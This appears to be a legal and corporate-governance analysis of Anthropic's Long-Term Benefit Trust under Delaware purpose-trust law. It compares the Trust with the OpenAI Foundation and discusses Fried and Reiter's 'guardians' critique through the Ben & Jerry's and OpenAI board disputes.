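Courts in England and most American states traditionally refused to enforce trusts for noncharitable purposes. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman left property to a bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved. Sir William Grant held that benevolence was wider than charity, so the gift needed identifiable beneficiaries. "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance," he wrote. The bishop had to give the property to the woman's relatives.

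Judges also worried that property might stay tied for ever to a private aim of no public value, though they made small exceptions for matters such as graves and pets. The Uniform Trust Code allows a wider range of purposes, but section 409 lets a court enforce such a trust for only twenty-one years, which would be of little use to a company meant to outlast its founders.

Delaware solved the first problem by letting someone other than a beneficiary enforce the trust. Section 3556 of the Delaware Code, *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), makes a trust valid if its declared purpose is "not impossible of attainment", and it sets no time limit. The trust document can appoint an enforcer. If it doesn't, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery appoints one. Anyone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public can ask the court to appoint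 or remove an enforcer.

Anthropic's trust agreement gives enforcement power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Neither is an ideal enforcer. If the trustees became too lenient, the company would have to sue the people who elect most of its board. Stockholders are more likely to sue trustees for sacrificing profit than for neglecting safety. Someone who feared harm from Anthropic's models would have only a general public interest, and could not even ask the court to appoint a better enforcer.

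Such a person could buy the right to sue Anthropic's directors, though not the trustees. Delaware lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit if they own at least 2% of the company or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Courts give directors a lot of room in how they balance the two. But a rich critic or a safety charity with an endowment could afford the shares needed to sue, and before the listing they would have needed 2% of the whole company.

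### If the Trust could no longer serve its purpose

Section 3541 of the Delaware Code, the state's narrow redirection rule, would apply to the Trust whether or not it is charitable. If either of the section's grounds for failure applied, the Court of Chancery would have to modify or end the Trust and direct its property in a way that fits its creator's purposes, unless the trust document provided otherwise.

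A court would begin with Anthropic's trust agreement. If the stockholders had validly voted to dissolve the Trust, the court would enforce the agreement's terms on what happens to the Class T share. It could decide whether the vote had met the required majority, but it could not preserve the Trust merely because the Trust's work was valuable.

Without such a vote, the party asking for a change would have to show that the Trust had no purpose left to serve. Suppose Anthropic stopped training AI models in 2035 and made its money by renting out data centres. The trustees could still elect directors who wanted to return to the original mission, so the Trust would still have a purpose and the court would probably have no power to make the change. The same would be true if the trustees became careless or loyal to the founders, because their failure would be a reason to enforce the Trust or replace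 them, not to redirect its property.

A government takeover of all Anthropic's models would make a stronger case. Section 3541 defines a noncharitable purpose by referring to section 3556, which covers only purposes that are possible to achieve, although section 3541 itself does not mention impossibility. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Trust would no longer serve a noncharitable purpose, as the statute defines it, once the Trust's aim became impossible. No known reported case has tested this argument. If a court accepted it, impossibility would bear more directly on Anthropic's Trust than on a Delaware charity.

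The judge would then have to decide what to do with one share. The obvious order would transfer it to new trustees or to an independent body that works on AI safety, but the new holder could use it only to choose Anthropic's directors. That power comes from Anthropic's certificate, so a court could not turn the share into a vote at whichever company had become the most dangerous. Selling the share to fund research would not work either, because it pays nothing and a buyer would want it only for control, which the Trust exists to keep from the wrong people.

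A merger could leave even less. If another company bought Anthropic and cancelled the Class T share, the Trust would probably receive little or nothing, because the share has no economic rights. Suppose investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the figure KSL gives for its expected valuation, and would pay 10% more to be free of the Trust. The extra $150 billion would go to stockholders. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, would gain through its ordinary shares if it gave up control. An enforcer trying to protect the Trust would therefore have to go to court before the merger closed, which is why the advance notice matters.

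The trustees and the company might also be able to change the Trust's purpose without going to court. Section 3541 permits such a change with the written consent of the trust's creators, fiduciaries and beneficiaries. Anthropic says it created the Trust, and a purpose trust has no ordinary beneficiaries. If Anthropic is also the creator in law, the decision might be left to the trustees and a board whose majority they had elected.

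The two labs therefore differ on almost every point that matters to cy-près.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Class N shares that choose the directors, and a large stake in ordinary shares | One Class T share that elects most directors and has no economic rights |
| For what purpose | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; charitable | To help Anthropic balance its public benefit against other interests; probably not charitable |
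| Who enforces it | Mainly the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders |
| Who can change it | The Foundation's board, though existing assets may stay bound to the old purpose | A stockholder supermajority under the original design; founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing |
| What happens on failure | The assets stay in charitable use, through cy-près or the rules on dissolution | The trust agreement decides; otherwise the court applies section 3541, with no wealth to redirect |

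### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Critics of both structures usually expect the people guarding the mission to be too weak, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that they may also be too strong. They call people "guardians" if they appoint their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. Investors can't replace guardians, and no firm can write a bonus scheme that reliably rewards them for benefiting humanity. A guardian may therefore cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble" by costing investors a great deal and still setting back the mission.

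Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. They settled disputes privately for about twenty years. But the directors wanted to stop some of the ice cream's sales in Israel and the territories it controls, and in July 2021 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several American states sold Unilever securities, customers organised counterboycotts and an activist investor got involved. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories.

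Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. They argue that the directors nearly wiped out investors and also set back their own mission, because all but one director left and some of the most safety-minded researchers later started potential competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried thinks the October 2025 restructuring did not solve the underlying problem.

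They judge Anthropic more favourably because of its failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". Investors who can dismiss the trustees have less to fear from them, but the trustees also have less power to protect the public. They predict that few companies will choose guardians without such a switch after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. They also doubt that one or two companies with guardians would help society much, because competitors would take up any profitable work those companies refused.

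The argument is a useful corrective, but it rests on two failures, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. They count only three companies with this structure. They leave out charities that control companies, such as the Hershey trust, because those charities' interests are much closer to investors'. Ben & Jerry's is also weak evidence about how much guardians cost. Unilever did lose billions in market value during the dispute, but it also made an unpopular £50 billion offer for GSK's consumer health business in that period. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the article.)

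The OpenAI example has a different weakness. To show that the directors damaged their mission, one needs some idea of what would have happened if they had kept Altman, since the same researchers might have left anyway. Staff and investors were also able to defeat the directors, which fits the older complaint that guardians are too weak at least as well as it fits the new one.

That older complaint appears in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, the note warns that a drift from social aims towards profit may be "inevitable". It calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", because they have unusual influence over an AI company and will care more about its profits than its mission. The staff's role in Altman's return supports the claim about influence, but their motives are disputed.

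Anthropic's offering makes the note's concern more pressing and changes the argument Fried and Reiter published in May 2026. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock market today may have little hope of removing the trustees, so to that investor the Trust looks more like OpenAI's structure than it did in their article. If Mowshowitz is right, though, the trustees still have to keep the confidence of the founders and employees, most of whom own shares.

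The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which will not reduce their Class F votes. The pledge should weaken the profit motive but not remove it. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the fifth they keep would still be worth about $4 billion each. The trustees were supposed to be the people at Anthropic with no money at stake, and it is awkward that founders with this much at stake may be able to overrule them.

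Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, would rely less on each company's own design and amend corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both directors elected by the Trust. A legal requirement would keep such a committee in place if the Trust disappeared, but it would not determine who chose the members. Without the Trust, that choice would fall to the founders or other stockholders.
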